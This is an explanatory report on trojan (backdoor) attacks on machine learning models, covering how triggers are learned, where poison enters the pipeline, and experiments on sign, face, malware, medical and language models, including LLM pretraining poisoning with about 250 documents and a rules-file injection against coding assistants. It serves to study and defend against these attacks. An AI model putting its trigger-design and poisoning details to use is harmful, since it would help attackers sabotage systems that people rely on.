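# Trojan attacks on machine learning models: real-world scenarios and consequences for society

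## What a trojan is and how one could get into a model

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule in a machine learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a secret signal, called a trigger, it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses, a phrase or a topic. The name comes from ordinary computing, where a trojan is a harmful program inside a useful one. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) points out that an infected computer keeps running well while the trojan works in the background, just as a trojaned model keeps its accuracy, so the owner has no reason to look in either case.

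*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack, using classifiers for handwritten digits and street signs. At the time, training a large network took weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a network that somebody else had trained. The paper examined what a dishonest trainer could hide in such a network. Two papers from 2018 showed that attackers could do without things they had seemed to need. Liu and colleagues planted trojans in finished networks without the original training data. Shafahi and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs!*, poisoned a training set using only correctly labelled pictures, though their attack did not use a trigger.

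IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme on AI trojans, in February 2019, and work began in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), came out in January 2026. It calls the threat real and strategic, but also says that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". The way a trojan forms helps explain how both statements can be true.

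### How a model learns a second rule

A classifier takes an input, such as a picture, and gives it a label. It does this with a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights, the developer starts with examples that people have already labelled. A training algorithm runs each example through the formula, compares the answer with the label, and computes a penalty, called the loss, for any mismatch. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over many passes through the examples, until the total loss is as small as it can make it. The developer writes no rules for recognizing, say, a handwritten seven, and the algorithm treats every label as correct, even if it is false.

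Suppose an attacker takes some training pictures of threes, fours and other digits, puts a small white square in the corner of each, and labels them all "seven". A model that uses only the digit's shape gets every one of these labels wrong, which adds to the total loss. Responding to the square as well lowers the loss without reducing accuracy on clean pictures, where the square never appears, so training adjusts the weights to do this. The trained model reads the digit in clean pictures but answers "seven" when there is a square.

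*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out the mathematics of an attack on a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker shifts a fraction π of the examples in one class by a trigger of strength α and flips their labels. The poisoned examples activate a previously idle part of the neuron, which then detects the trigger. The effect on clean accuracy is proportional to π², so when π is 1%, the effect is on the order of one part in ten thousand.

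The theory also predicts how much stronger a trigger must be to succeed equally often with fewer poisoned examples. In a model that can only reweight fixed features of its input, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned fraction, so an attacker who uses a hundred times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times stronger. In a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction requires a trigger about three times stronger. On simulated data built from the statistics of handwritten threes and eights, with 1% of one class poisoned and a weak trigger, the attack worked 97% of the time on the feature-learning neuron and 15% of the time on the fixed-feature one. A single neuron separating two classes is much simpler than a commercial system, but the reason for the result is general. Networks are useful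 because they can learn new regularities from data, and a trigger is one of the regularities they can learn.

### Why the test score does not change

Researchers describe a trojaned model by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compute attack success rate in the usual way, adding the trigger only to test images outside the attacker's chosen class. If that class is "seven", labelling a real seven as "seven" doesn't show that the trigger worked.

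MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the split used in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). An attacker could add the square to 600 of the training images (1%) and change their labels to "seven", leaving the other 59,400 unchanged. No test image has a square. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers in image classification, provides realistic scores for this case. One network, GoogLeNet, averaged 98.75% on MNIST after training on unaltered images and 98.64% after training with 1% of the images altered. On 10,000 test images, that is 9,875 correct answers compared with 9,864.

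The difference is 11 images, which is less than the variation among the honestly trained models (about 12 images) or among the poisoned ones (17). Another network, VGG, scored slightly higher with the poison than without it. A real owner would see only the score of 98.64%, which looks fine, and would have no honestly trained model's score to compare it with.

The attacker takes the same test set, removes the sevens, and adds the square to the remaining 9,000 or so images. If the model labels 8,730 of them "seven", the attack success rate is 97%. The same model's clean score doesn't reflect this because it counts only images without squares, and testing on a million clean images instead of 10,000 wouldn't help. If five of the 10,000 test images happened to contain a similar mark, they would cause at most five errors and lower the score by at most 0.05 percentage points. The owner doesn't know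 the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate.

Holding back part of a poisoned collection for testing doesn't help either. Some of the held-back images would also have squares and false labels, and the trojaned model would be scored as correct for predicting those labels.

However, an attempt to implant a trojan can fail. In the *SoK* experiments with the older network AlexNet on MNIST, the attack succeeded only about 10% of the time when the trigger square was 4% or 6% of the image's width. At 8%, the success rate could reach 80%. Black squares in the corner worked poorly because the corners of MNIST images are already black. An attacker who cannot test triggers on the victim's system has to guess at such details.

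### Five things that are not trojans

Several other attacks and faults have similar names to trojans or look much like them from the outside. People often cite evidence about these other problems in arguments about trojans, even though it may not apply.

An attacker who only wants to make a model perform badly needs no trigger. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes how researchers fed a spam filter spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, after which the filter began to block legitimate mail. Such untargeted data poisoning usually lowers the model's score on ordinary tests. Khan and Abusaqer compared it with a trojan, using 8,000 training images from MNIST. Giving a fifth of the images random wrong labels reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple classifier, from 90.1% to 83.0%.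 When they instead added a trigger to a fifth of the images and gave those images one fixed wrong label, accuracy stayed at 89.8% and the trigger worked 99% of the time. The contrast was much weaker for a random forest, another type of classifier, which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy even with random labels.

Adversarial examples are inputs crafted to fool a model whose training was not tampered with. NIST cites black and white stickers that made a classifier misread a real road sign. To make an adversarial example, the attacker has to search for a pattern that fools the existing model, whereas with a trojan, as Gu and colleagues point out, the attacker can choose any pattern, including one nobody would notice. The two attacks are hard to tell apart afterwards, because a patch on an image that changes the model's answer could be either. The TrojAI evaluators had to make their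 test models resistant to adversarial examples so that contestants would not mistake them for trojans.

Instructions hidden in a prompt don't change the model itself. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on coding assistants in which someone hides instructions in a shared configuration file, and the assistant reads the file and writes insecure code. The attack, which its discoverers named the "Rules File Backdoor", can persist in a project for a long time, but deleting the file ends it, whereas the owner of a model with a trojan has to change or replace the model.

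Model-file malware is malicious software packed into a model's files. A user downloads a file labeled as a photo classifier, and opening it runs an attacker's program on the user's computer. Malicious models of this sort have turned up on public repositories, and they did not rely on hidden triggers, as Reese and colleagues note. A scanner that looks for suspicious code can catch this malware, but it can't detect a trojan, because a trojan consists of model weights and not code.

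Natural trojans are triggers that a model learns by accident, without anyone planting them. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) proposes that an outsider can find such associations by sending a model many varied queries and observing its answers, and can then use them as triggers without changing the data or the weights. Because these weaknesses can arise by accident, investigators can't treat a trigger-like weakness alone as proof of sabotage.

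### Where a trojan can enter

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each stage of making a model as a security boundary, and argues that the word "poisoning" is too vague because what is poisoned differs from stage to stage. The possible attackers also differ by stage. They may be outsiders with no special access, insiders at the developer, or suppliers of data, software, models or computing.

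An attacker's first opportunity to plant a trojan is while the training data is being collected and labelled. The TrojAI documentation mentions crowdsourced datasets of a billion entries, which are impractical to clean or monitor. An outsider can add altered examples to a dataset that accepts public contributions, and a labelling contractor or an employee can change the labels. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to change the labels. For example, threat intelligence platforms accept suspicious files from the public and label them with antivirus tools, so an attacker can submit doctored files that the platform then labels correctly. NIST adds that such attacks typically require more poisoned examples than attacks that change the labels.

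Attackers can also supply data that developers want to use. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a dataset, or a whole benchmark (a standard test developers use to compare models), that raises the scores of models trained on it. The higher scores attract developers, and training on the data also implants the trojan.

Scraping, the automatic copying of public web pages, lets people the developer has never dealt with influence the training data. The attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) needs no privileged access, only that a set of poisoned documents end up in a large crawl of the web. Reese and colleagues describe another vulnerability in datasets whose contents are hosted on many different servers. Some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can choose what later downloaders receive from it.

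An attacker can use the training software to put a trojan in a model even when the data are clean. NIST lists control of source code as a separate capability, which lets the attacker change the learning algorithm or a library it depends on, including the random number generator. Jin and colleagues also include attacks through the hardware that runs the model. Maintainers of a library count as suppliers, and an engineer who can edit the training scripts counts as an insider. A company hired to do all the training has the most options. In the scheme of Gu and colleagues, it can add examples, change the settings, or write the weights by hand.

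Many developers download a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained, instead of doing the initial training themselves. In an attack through such a model, the attacker is either its publisher or an outsider posing as a trusted publisher. The attacker can tamper with the network's structure as well as its weights, for instance by building the trigger into a standard component.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. It gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned examples, and the attacker needs fewer of them to make up a given share of the data. Poisoning 1% of a dataset takes 600 images if the dataset has 60,000, but only 20 if it has 2,000. A trojan already in the pretrained model may also survive fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attack Scenarios* (Maaroof, 2025) describes a related case, federated learning, in which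 several participants train a joint model without sharing their data. Each participant sends in updates to the model's weights, and a dishonest one can send updates that contain a trojan.

The last point of entry is hosting, when an attacker can alter a finished model on the vendor's servers or on its way to the user. The TrojAI documentation describes this possibility for models that were clean when training ended. The attacker may be an intruder who exploits a badly configured hosting platform or an employee who already has access.

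States have the same entry points as other attackers but more resources to exploit them. A state can recruit an insider, pressure a supplier under its jurisdiction, or maintain poisoned web pages for years without needing a financial return.

### Four steps to a real attack

A real attack has to complete four steps, which the rest of the report calls entry, survival, activation and harm. In the entry step, the attacker gets the hidden rule into the training process or the model. The rule then has to survive data filtering, accuracy tests, further training and any inspection until the model is in use. Activation happens when somebody or something presents the trigger to the deployed model. Harm happens if the resulting wrong answer does damage, which depends on whether a second sensor or a human reviewer backs up the model.

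An attacker has to activate a trojan as well as plant it, which is easy to overlook. NIST observes that trojans are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. According to the TrojAI documentation, the trigger must also be rare in normal operation, or the model will misbehave at random and expose the trojan. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that hardly ever occurs by accident but can be shown to the model on demand, or one that occurs naturally at times the attacker can predict. A sticker on a stop sign would work for an attacker willing to go to the junction. It is much harder to think of a suitable trigger for a model that reads only a bank's internal records.

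An attack success rate of 97% is therefore how often a trojan works once it is in the model, has survived and has met its trigger, not the overall chance that an attack succeeds. In most laboratory experiments, researchers put the trojan in and present the trigger themselves. These experiments are good evidence on whether the hidden rule forms and, if they include further training, on whether it survives. Measurements of the web provide evidence on entry through scraped data. Audits of repositories can show what is available to download, but not whether anyone ever used a trigger. Detection trials test whether trojans survive inspection. Scenario analysis examines harm and usually assumes the three earlier steps, while surveys of organisations show who is exposed and who checks. Only case reports can follow an attack through all four steps, and they cover only the attacks that somebody noticed.

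The reported absence of hidden triggers in the wild is strong evidence against frequent, completed attacks with visible damage, because people investigate crashes and frauds. It is weaker evidence against trojans that have entered a model but have not been triggered, since such a model behaves like a clean one until the trigger arrives. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors, run on models from public repositories, found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but this result is only as reliable as the detectors.

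## Experiments on classifiers for signs, faces, malware and medical images

Jin and colleagues observe that most trojan experiments on classifiers take place in a "laboratory" environment with standard datasets such as MNIST. Nearly all of them assume that the attacker can get the trojan into the model, but they differ in how the trojan is activated. In the simplest designs, a program pastes the trigger into an image file just before the model reads it. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) that doing this to a working system would require access to the software that handles the images. A physical trigger, such as a sticker or a scarf, removes that need because the camera captures it with the rest of the scene. The attacker only has to get the object in front of the lens, but loses control over the light,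 distance and angle, and the model may not respond to a trigger that looks different from the one it learned.

### Road signs

In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and classifies objects in a picture, on 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. In their scenario, the attacker is the company that does the training. They pasted an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs.

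A network trained without a trojan classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly on average. The three trojaned networks scored 89.3% (square trigger), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower), and they misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. The bomb network did much worse on clean speed-limit signs than its average suggests, getting only 76.3% right compared with 88.3% for the network without a trojan. An owner who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious.

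For a physical test, the team stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign in the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A trigger learned from squares pasted into images can therefore carry over to real paper, but one photograph doesn't show how often this would happen, and no car acted on the wrong label.

The same paper tests whether the trojan survives when the network is retrained for a new task. A user downloads the trojaned US network and fine-tunes it on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which are sorted into five classes. The user keeps the early layers, which detect general features such as edges, and retrains the last three from scratch. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network derived from a US model without the trojan. When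 the signs carried the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

The trojan survived in a weak form. It made errors more common without producing an answer of the attacker's choice, and the network still read most triggered signs correctly. The 25-point drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, in which the attacker amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger. In one such version, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs, but it also fell to 68.3% on clean signs, which makes the model less attractive to download.

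A later paper, *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), used traffic cones as triggers to mislead the software that finds lane markings. The team tested the attack on real roads, with cameras on a small unmanned vehicle and a Baidu Apollo car, and varied the distance between the trigger and the camera. In one scene, the small vehicle's software mistook a right turn for a left turn. These tests are better evidence than a single photograph that a physical trigger can activate a backdoor, but pictures of individual predictions don't give a success rate for a moving car.

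The practical drawback of cones and stickers, according to Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *FIGhost*, is that they affect every passing vehicle, the attacker can't choose the moment, and somebody has to come back to remove them. Yuan and colleagues instead marked signs with fluorescent ink, which is invisible in ordinary light and appears under an ultraviolet lamp as a red heart that could pass for graffiti. The attacker paints the sign in advance and later switches the trigger on from a distance.

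The ink looks different as the distance, the daylight and the strength of the lamp change, so the team photographed it under various conditions, generated the intermediate cases with video software, and trained the model on the whole range. They report that the attack worked on physical signs despite changes in the environment, against both ordinary detectors and models that combine vision and language. That tolerance came from the training, which this attacker fully controls. An outsider who could only contribute a few pictures would find it harder to cover so many conditions. The scenario also assumes that a carmaker will adopt a model that the attacker has uploaded to a public platform.

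### Faces

A trojan is easier to activate in a face recognition system, because the attacker will be standing in front of the camera anyway. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) mentions that face recognition is used in phones, smart home hubs and Australia's automated border gates, called SmartGates.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a much weaker attacker than Gu and colleagues did. This attacker can add a few pictures to the training data but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. Such an attacker might work on the data team of a company that is replacing its door badges with face recognition. The attacker pastes the same glasses onto a variety of faces and labels them all with the name of one target, perhaps a colleague who can open more doors. In the experiments, the training data held around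 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos.

With 57 poisoned pictures, about one in 10,000, the network identified roughly 90% of the faces wearing the pasted glasses as the target with more than 85% confidence. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a network without the trojan. Other glasses did not set off the trojan. The figure of one in 10,000 understates the change to the target's own pictures. The average person in the collection had about 470 pictures, so 57 extra ones would make up around a tenth of the pictures under an average target's name.

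The choice of glasses mattered a great deal when the attacker tried to hide them. Chen and colleagues made the pasted glasses faint in the training pictures, so that a human checker would hardly notice them, and used them at full strength in the attack. With 57 training pictures, the success rate was above 90% for purple sunglasses but 7% for large black-framed reading glasses. With 577 pictures, every pattern they tried passed 90%. The attack needed more pictures when training started from a clean pretrained model. Even with clearly visible purple sunglasses, 115 pictures gave 86%, and it took 230 to reach 93%.

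One face-recognition attack needed only five pictures, all slightly altered copies of a single photograph of a face, labeled with someone else's name. It succeeded in all ten trials. But the test images were also altered copies of that photograph, so the result doesn't show that a new photograph of the same person would fool the system.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018), by another team, reproduced the sunglasses trojan with a clean accuracy of 97.8% and an attack success rate of 100%. This confirms that models learn the hidden rule reliably, but the glasses were again digital.

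In their own physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing real sunglasses and then real reading glasses. They tested each friend on a model that had not been trained on that friend's face. Its poisoned pictures were the photographs of the other four friends and edited pictures of people from the YouTube collection. With 40 poisoned pictures, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two friends. For the other three, some photographs failed even with 200. The reading glasses did worse, although with 80 poisoned pictures each friend passed as the target from at least one of the five angles. That might be enough for an intruder who can try a door repeatedly, but not for one who gets a single attempt in front of a guard.

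Wenger and colleagues ran a larger physical test. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, taking 535 pictures of plain faces and 2,670 of faces with one of seven ordinary objects. They then fine-tuned three pretrained face networks to tell the volunteers apart. The attacker can add falsely labelled photographs to the training data but doesn't control the training. The table gives the results when a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned. Networks trained without poisoned photographs correctly identified the person in 99% to 100% of clean photographs.

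| Object worn | Success: VGG16 | Success: DenseNet | Success: ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy of the three | Success when the attacker supplied 10 of 75 people (VGG16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% | 97% |
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% | 85% |
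| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% | 68% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% | not tested |

Wenger and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, which is true for VGG16 with every object except the earrings. On the other two networks, the dots and tattoos lowered clean accuracy by between 7 and 10 percentage points, which an owner would probably notice in a task that a network without a trojan performs almost perfectly. Sunglasses are the only object in the table that worked well on all three networks with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

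Wenger and colleagues found that the attacker needed to poison 15% to 25% of the data, compared with 0.01% in the earlier study by Chen and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the size of the datasets. Wenger and colleagues trained on about 428 clean photographs, so those percentages correspond to about 75 to 143 poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues used 57 poisoned digital pictures, or up to 200 in the physical test. For face triggers, the number of poisoned pictures may be a better guide to the attacker's effort than their percentage.

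Earrings failed as triggers because the networks relied mainly on the middle of the face, and earrings sit outside it. When the team digitally moved the earrings there, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered the success rate with sunglasses from 99% to 81%.

The researchers also blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise to them, to imitate a poor camera or a slow connection. Sunglasses and bandanas still triggered the attack even when these changes made the network worse at recognizing ordinary faces. Some smaller objects became less effective at about the same rate as the network became less accurate, so the attack usually still worked on images clear enough for the network to recognize faces.

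In the last column of the table, the attacker is more like a dishonest crowdworker who contributes pictures of ten people to a collection that also contains 65 public figures. The attacker poisons a quarter of these pictures and targets one of the public figures. Larger objects still worked as triggers, but tape succeeded only about two-thirds of the time.

The two studies reached different results on whether the attacker needs real photographs to poison the training data. Chen and colleagues found that they had to mix real pictures with edited ones. Wenger and colleagues poisoned networks using only pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, and people wearing the real objects then set off the trojan. The results may differ because Wenger and colleagues poisoned a much larger share of the data, up to 40%. If edited pictures are enough, the attacker doesn't need anyone to pose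 with the object.

Both teams showed that real objects in still photographs could activate the trojan, and assumed that this would let a person in. They also tested the recognition model by itself, but a secure system may first check whether a live person or a printed photograph is in front of the camera. This check is also a classifier, and an attacker could put a trojan in it to make it accept a photograph of a legitimate user. Research on this possibility remains "notably limited", according to *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025). Without it, nobody can say how often a person wearing the trigger sunglasses would get through a complete border gate.

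Attackers in newer experiments use makeup and hats as well as glasses, which makes the trigger harder for a guard to spot. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) developed a method that can help a model's owner identify a suspected worn trigger. Its five best guesses included the correct object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

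### Malware

An attacker could plausibly plant a trojan in a malware detector, because security firms train their detectors on files from public threat intelligence platforms, to which the attacker can contribute. Activating the trojan is easy, since the attacker writes the malware and can build the trigger into it.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, developed such an attack. The attacker gives harmless programs a particular combination of measurable properties and submits them to the platforms, whose antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. A firm's detector trained on these programs learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software. The attacker later gives new malware the same combination so that the detector will classify it as harmless. To choose the properties, the team used SHAP,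 a technique that estimates how far each property of a file pushes a model towards classifying it as harmless or malicious.

Researchers tested a trojan attack on malware classifiers using EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious, each described by 2,351 numerical properties. They first attacked LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees. With 6,000 altered programs, 1% of the training set, and a trigger of eight properties, the trojaned model missed more than 97% of the malware that a clean model would have caught. With 1,500 altered programs, it missed more than half. Accuracy on programs without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Small triggers worked less well against a neural network, but a trigger of 128 properties succeeded more than 99% of the time.

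These figures are for an attacker who can edit any of the properties, which real programs don't allow. Many properties depend on one another, and others come from calculations that are hard to reverse. The team wrote a tool to alter real Windows programs, but it could reliably set only 17 of the 2,351 properties. Under that limit, again with 1% of the data altered, the most effective version of the attack on LightGBM let 44% of the triggered malware through. A version designed to blend in with ordinary software let through 17%. When the attacker also had no access to the model and saw only a fifth of the training data, about 11% got through, or 40% if they altered 4% of the data (24,000 programs).

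Adding a trigger can also break a program. Severi and colleagues added one to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing suspicious files. The tool that inserts the trigger failed on some programs, mostly because they were already too large. All the harmless programs it altered kept their harmless label, and two commercial antivirus engines also classified them as harmless. Of the altered malware, 61% to 66% was still harmful. The attacker could have used up to 75% of the harmless programs and 47% of the malicious ones, which is more than enough for an attack that needs only a small share of the feed.

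The attack also worked on other file types. On a set of 10,000 PDFs, altering 1.5% of the training data let 79% of malicious documents containing the trigger evade detection. On Android apps, altering 2% let 57% of malicious apps containing the trigger do so.

The team added the altered files directly to a research dataset and did not send them through a real feed. The label tests make it plausible that such files could enter a firm's training data, but a firm may discard or reweight much of what it receives. The team also trained each detector only once, whereas firms retrain on newly collected files because malware changes constantly. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) treats each retraining as a new opportunity for the poisoner, but retraining may also remove the trojan if enough clean files with similar properties arrive. Other defences may limit the harm,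 since such a detector is often the first of several, and a firm that also runs suspicious files in a sandbox could still catch the malware by what it does.

Recent experiments confirm that malware detectors can learn such rules. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports average attack success rates between 90% and 100% on two other collections, Bodmas and Androzoo, when the detector worked alone. The survey *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025) describes an attack called Jigsaw Puzzle that works only for the attacker's own family of Android malware, so other criminals can't exploit it. It got past a trojan detector built to find triggers that work on any malicious file.

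Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't control the labels. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) casts doubt on that by exploiting disagreements between antivirus engines and learned detectors to get wrongly labelled files into the training data. The team targeted 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, taking labels from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 engines together, and found the attack effective when a single engine supplied the labels. It can also make a detector flag a legitimate company's software as malware. The attack uses no trigger, so it is targeted poisoning rather than a trojan. But trojans usually need fewer poisoned examples when the labels are false, so a way to falsify labels would also help trojan attackers.

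### Medical images

It is less obvious how an attacker would activate a trojan in a hospital. A patient rarely handles the image file, and a sticker on the skin would attract attention. *BadToken* (2025) used a mark already common on X-rays, the letter "L" that identifies the patient's left side. It targeted a model that writes reports from images. The team built its attack data from 2,000 chest X-rays, with diagnoses written by GPT-4, and trained the model to add a harmful suggestion to its report when the mark was present.

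On 50 test images, the attack worked 98% of the time, and the model also made the harmful suggestion for one image without the trigger. With so few images, four more failures would have lowered the success rate to 90%. If the trigger were a routine mark, hospital staff would unknowingly activate the attack by adding it to images, but the bad advice would then appear for many patients, giving doctors many chances to notice it. A rare mark would be safer for the attacker, but someone would have to add it deliberately.

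*Birds look like cars* (2025) attacked a type of network that is supposed to be easy to check because it shows which parts of an image support its answer. The attacker controls part of the training by fine-tuning the network. The team used four triggers, each placed in a random corner of the image, on photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. About 85% of triggered images changed the network's answer, though not necessarily to one the attacker chose. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to five percentage points. The trojan was considerably harder to plant in the bone X-ray models, and the paper's explanation is that those models are harder to train for any purpose. A network that barely learns its main task may be less able to learn a second rule.

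An attacker may need to poison only a few images when a hospital adapts a large pretrained medical model to its own needs. *BAPLe++* (2026) tests such an attack on X-rays and images of tissue samples. The user adapts the model with 32 images per class, and the attacker alters 5% of them, which is about three of the 64 images in a two-class task. An insider could supply three images more easily than an outsider could place thousands of files in a public feed, but a doctor could also look through all 64.

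Some medical tests are far from clinical practice. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) poisons 1%, 5% or 10% of a set of chest X-rays and trains a small purpose-built network on them. The images measure 28 by 28 pixels, far too coarse for a radiologist to read. This setup is useful for comparing detection methods, but it is weak evidence about a hospital's scanner software, where images are much larger and a doctor reads the result alongside the patient's history. The medical experiments also assume the attacker already has access, and they do not test whether a doctor would follow the model's wrong advice.

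### Compromised training software

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a weak poisoning attempt can become a strong one if the attacker also controls part of the software that trains the model. Developers commonly install add-ons that speed up training on particular chips, and some of these can read and change the numbers inside a model while it is learning. The attack combines a malicious add-on of this kind with an accomplice who contributes a poisoned picture to the training data.

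The picture contains the trigger and a faint pattern that serves as a secret signal to the add-on. When the add-on detects the signal, it removes the pattern and shows the picture to the model repeatedly in later rounds of training, increasing the picture's weight each time. By default, the picture ends up with about a thousand times its normal weight. The accomplice can choose any trigger because the add-on needs no information about it.

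The team used three standard collections of everyday pictures. On CIFAR-10, the smallest task, a single poisoned picture with a white square produced a success rate of 0.3% without the malicious add-on and 97.2% with it. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the add-on raised the rate from 0.1% to 92.9%. A second trigger, a slight warping of the whole image, gave similar results, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers then built the attack into ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for training and running models, and got the same success rates. This shows that the attack works in real software, but it isn't an independent replication, because both versions started from the same partly trained model and used the same data and random seed.

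Without the add-on, the white square also failed when it was on 0.5% of the pictures, with success rates below 1% on all three collections. Chen and colleagues had succeeded with a far smaller share of the pictures, using glasses that covered the part of the face their network relied on. Whether a low poisoning rate is enough therefore depends on the trigger and the task.

The attack is also good evidence that trojans can escape detection. Two filters that look for suspicious training examples caught at least 72% of the white-square pictures when these made up 2.5% of the data, but they missed a lone poisoned picture every time. None of five malware scanners flagged the add-on, which is less surprising because their rules didn't cover this type of attack.

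Gaining access is harder here than in the other experiments because the same developer must both install the malicious add-on and train on the accomplice's picture. Rahaman and colleagues point to real compromises of software packages that AI developers use, such as LiteLLM, but the attackers in that case wanted passwords and other credentials. An intruder with this much access could also try to alter the model directly, without a poisoned picture. Using the picture, however, lets the accomplice choose a trigger that isn't specified in the add-on, and the dataset, training script and finished model file all look normal to an auditor.

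## Experiments on language models and coding assistants

Large language models, which write text and computer code, learn from far more data than the classifiers for signs, faces and malware. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text mostly copied from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples so that it answers questions, refuses dangerous requests or operates other software. An outsider can influence the pretraining data by publishing web pages, but usually not the fine-tuning examples.

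### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to describe a pretraining attack by the percentage of the training text that the attacker controlled. By that measure, larger models are harder to attack because they need more training text, and a fixed percentage of it eventually amounts to more poisoned documents than any attacker could plausibly supply.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the smallest learned from 12 billion tokens and the largest from 260 billion. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the text to teach each model to produce nonsense after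 a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained each combination three times, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250. The team measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. Text is noticeably garbled when the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50, and the final increase was above 200 at every model size. Charts published by the AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that with 250 documents the effect was weakest in the smallest model, an increase of about 240, while the two largest reached 400 or more. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

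Predictions for large models differ greatly depending on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the text would have to place about 7,000 documents of this length in the smallest training set, 155,000 in the largest, and 600,000 in a set of a trillion tokens. If 250 documents are enough at any size, one person could produce them, and collecting more of the web would only give that person more places to publish them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the extra clean text doesn't protect larger models because these models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

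The team then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took a half-trained copy and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the text ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Phrases that resembled the trigger did not cause the switch. When the team continued training on clean text alone, the trojan slowly weakened, faster in some versions than in others. If an attacker's documents all come early in pretraining, the trojan might therefore lose some of its effect before training ends.

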